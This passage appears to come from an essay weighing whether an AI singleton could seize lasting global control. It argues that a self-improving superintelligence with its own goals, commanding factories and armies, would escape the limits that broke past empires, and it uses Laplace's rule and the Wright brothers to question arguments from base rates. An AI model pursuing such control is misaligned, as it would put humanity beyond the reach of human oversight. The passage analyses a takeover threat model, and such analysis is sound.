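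Believers in an AI singleton can answer that the same few obstacles stopped every earlier attempt, and that AI could remove them. Rivals caught up because human researchers work at similar speeds everywhere, and empires broke up because they needed the cooperation of the people they ruled. A superintelligence that improved itself within months and directed its own factories and armies would face neither problem. If it had its own goals, politicians' scruples would not restrain it either.

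A long record of failure can also end abruptly when a missing technology becomes available. Someone in 1901 who applied Laplace's rule to a thousand years without powered flight would have estimated about a 0.2% chance of it by the end of 1903, when the Wright brothers flew. The light petrol engine was better evidence about the prospects for flight than those thousand years. But the Wrights could test wings in a wind tunnel and crash gliders before they succeeded, whereas a project that tried to disarm every nuclear power would have to succeed the first time.
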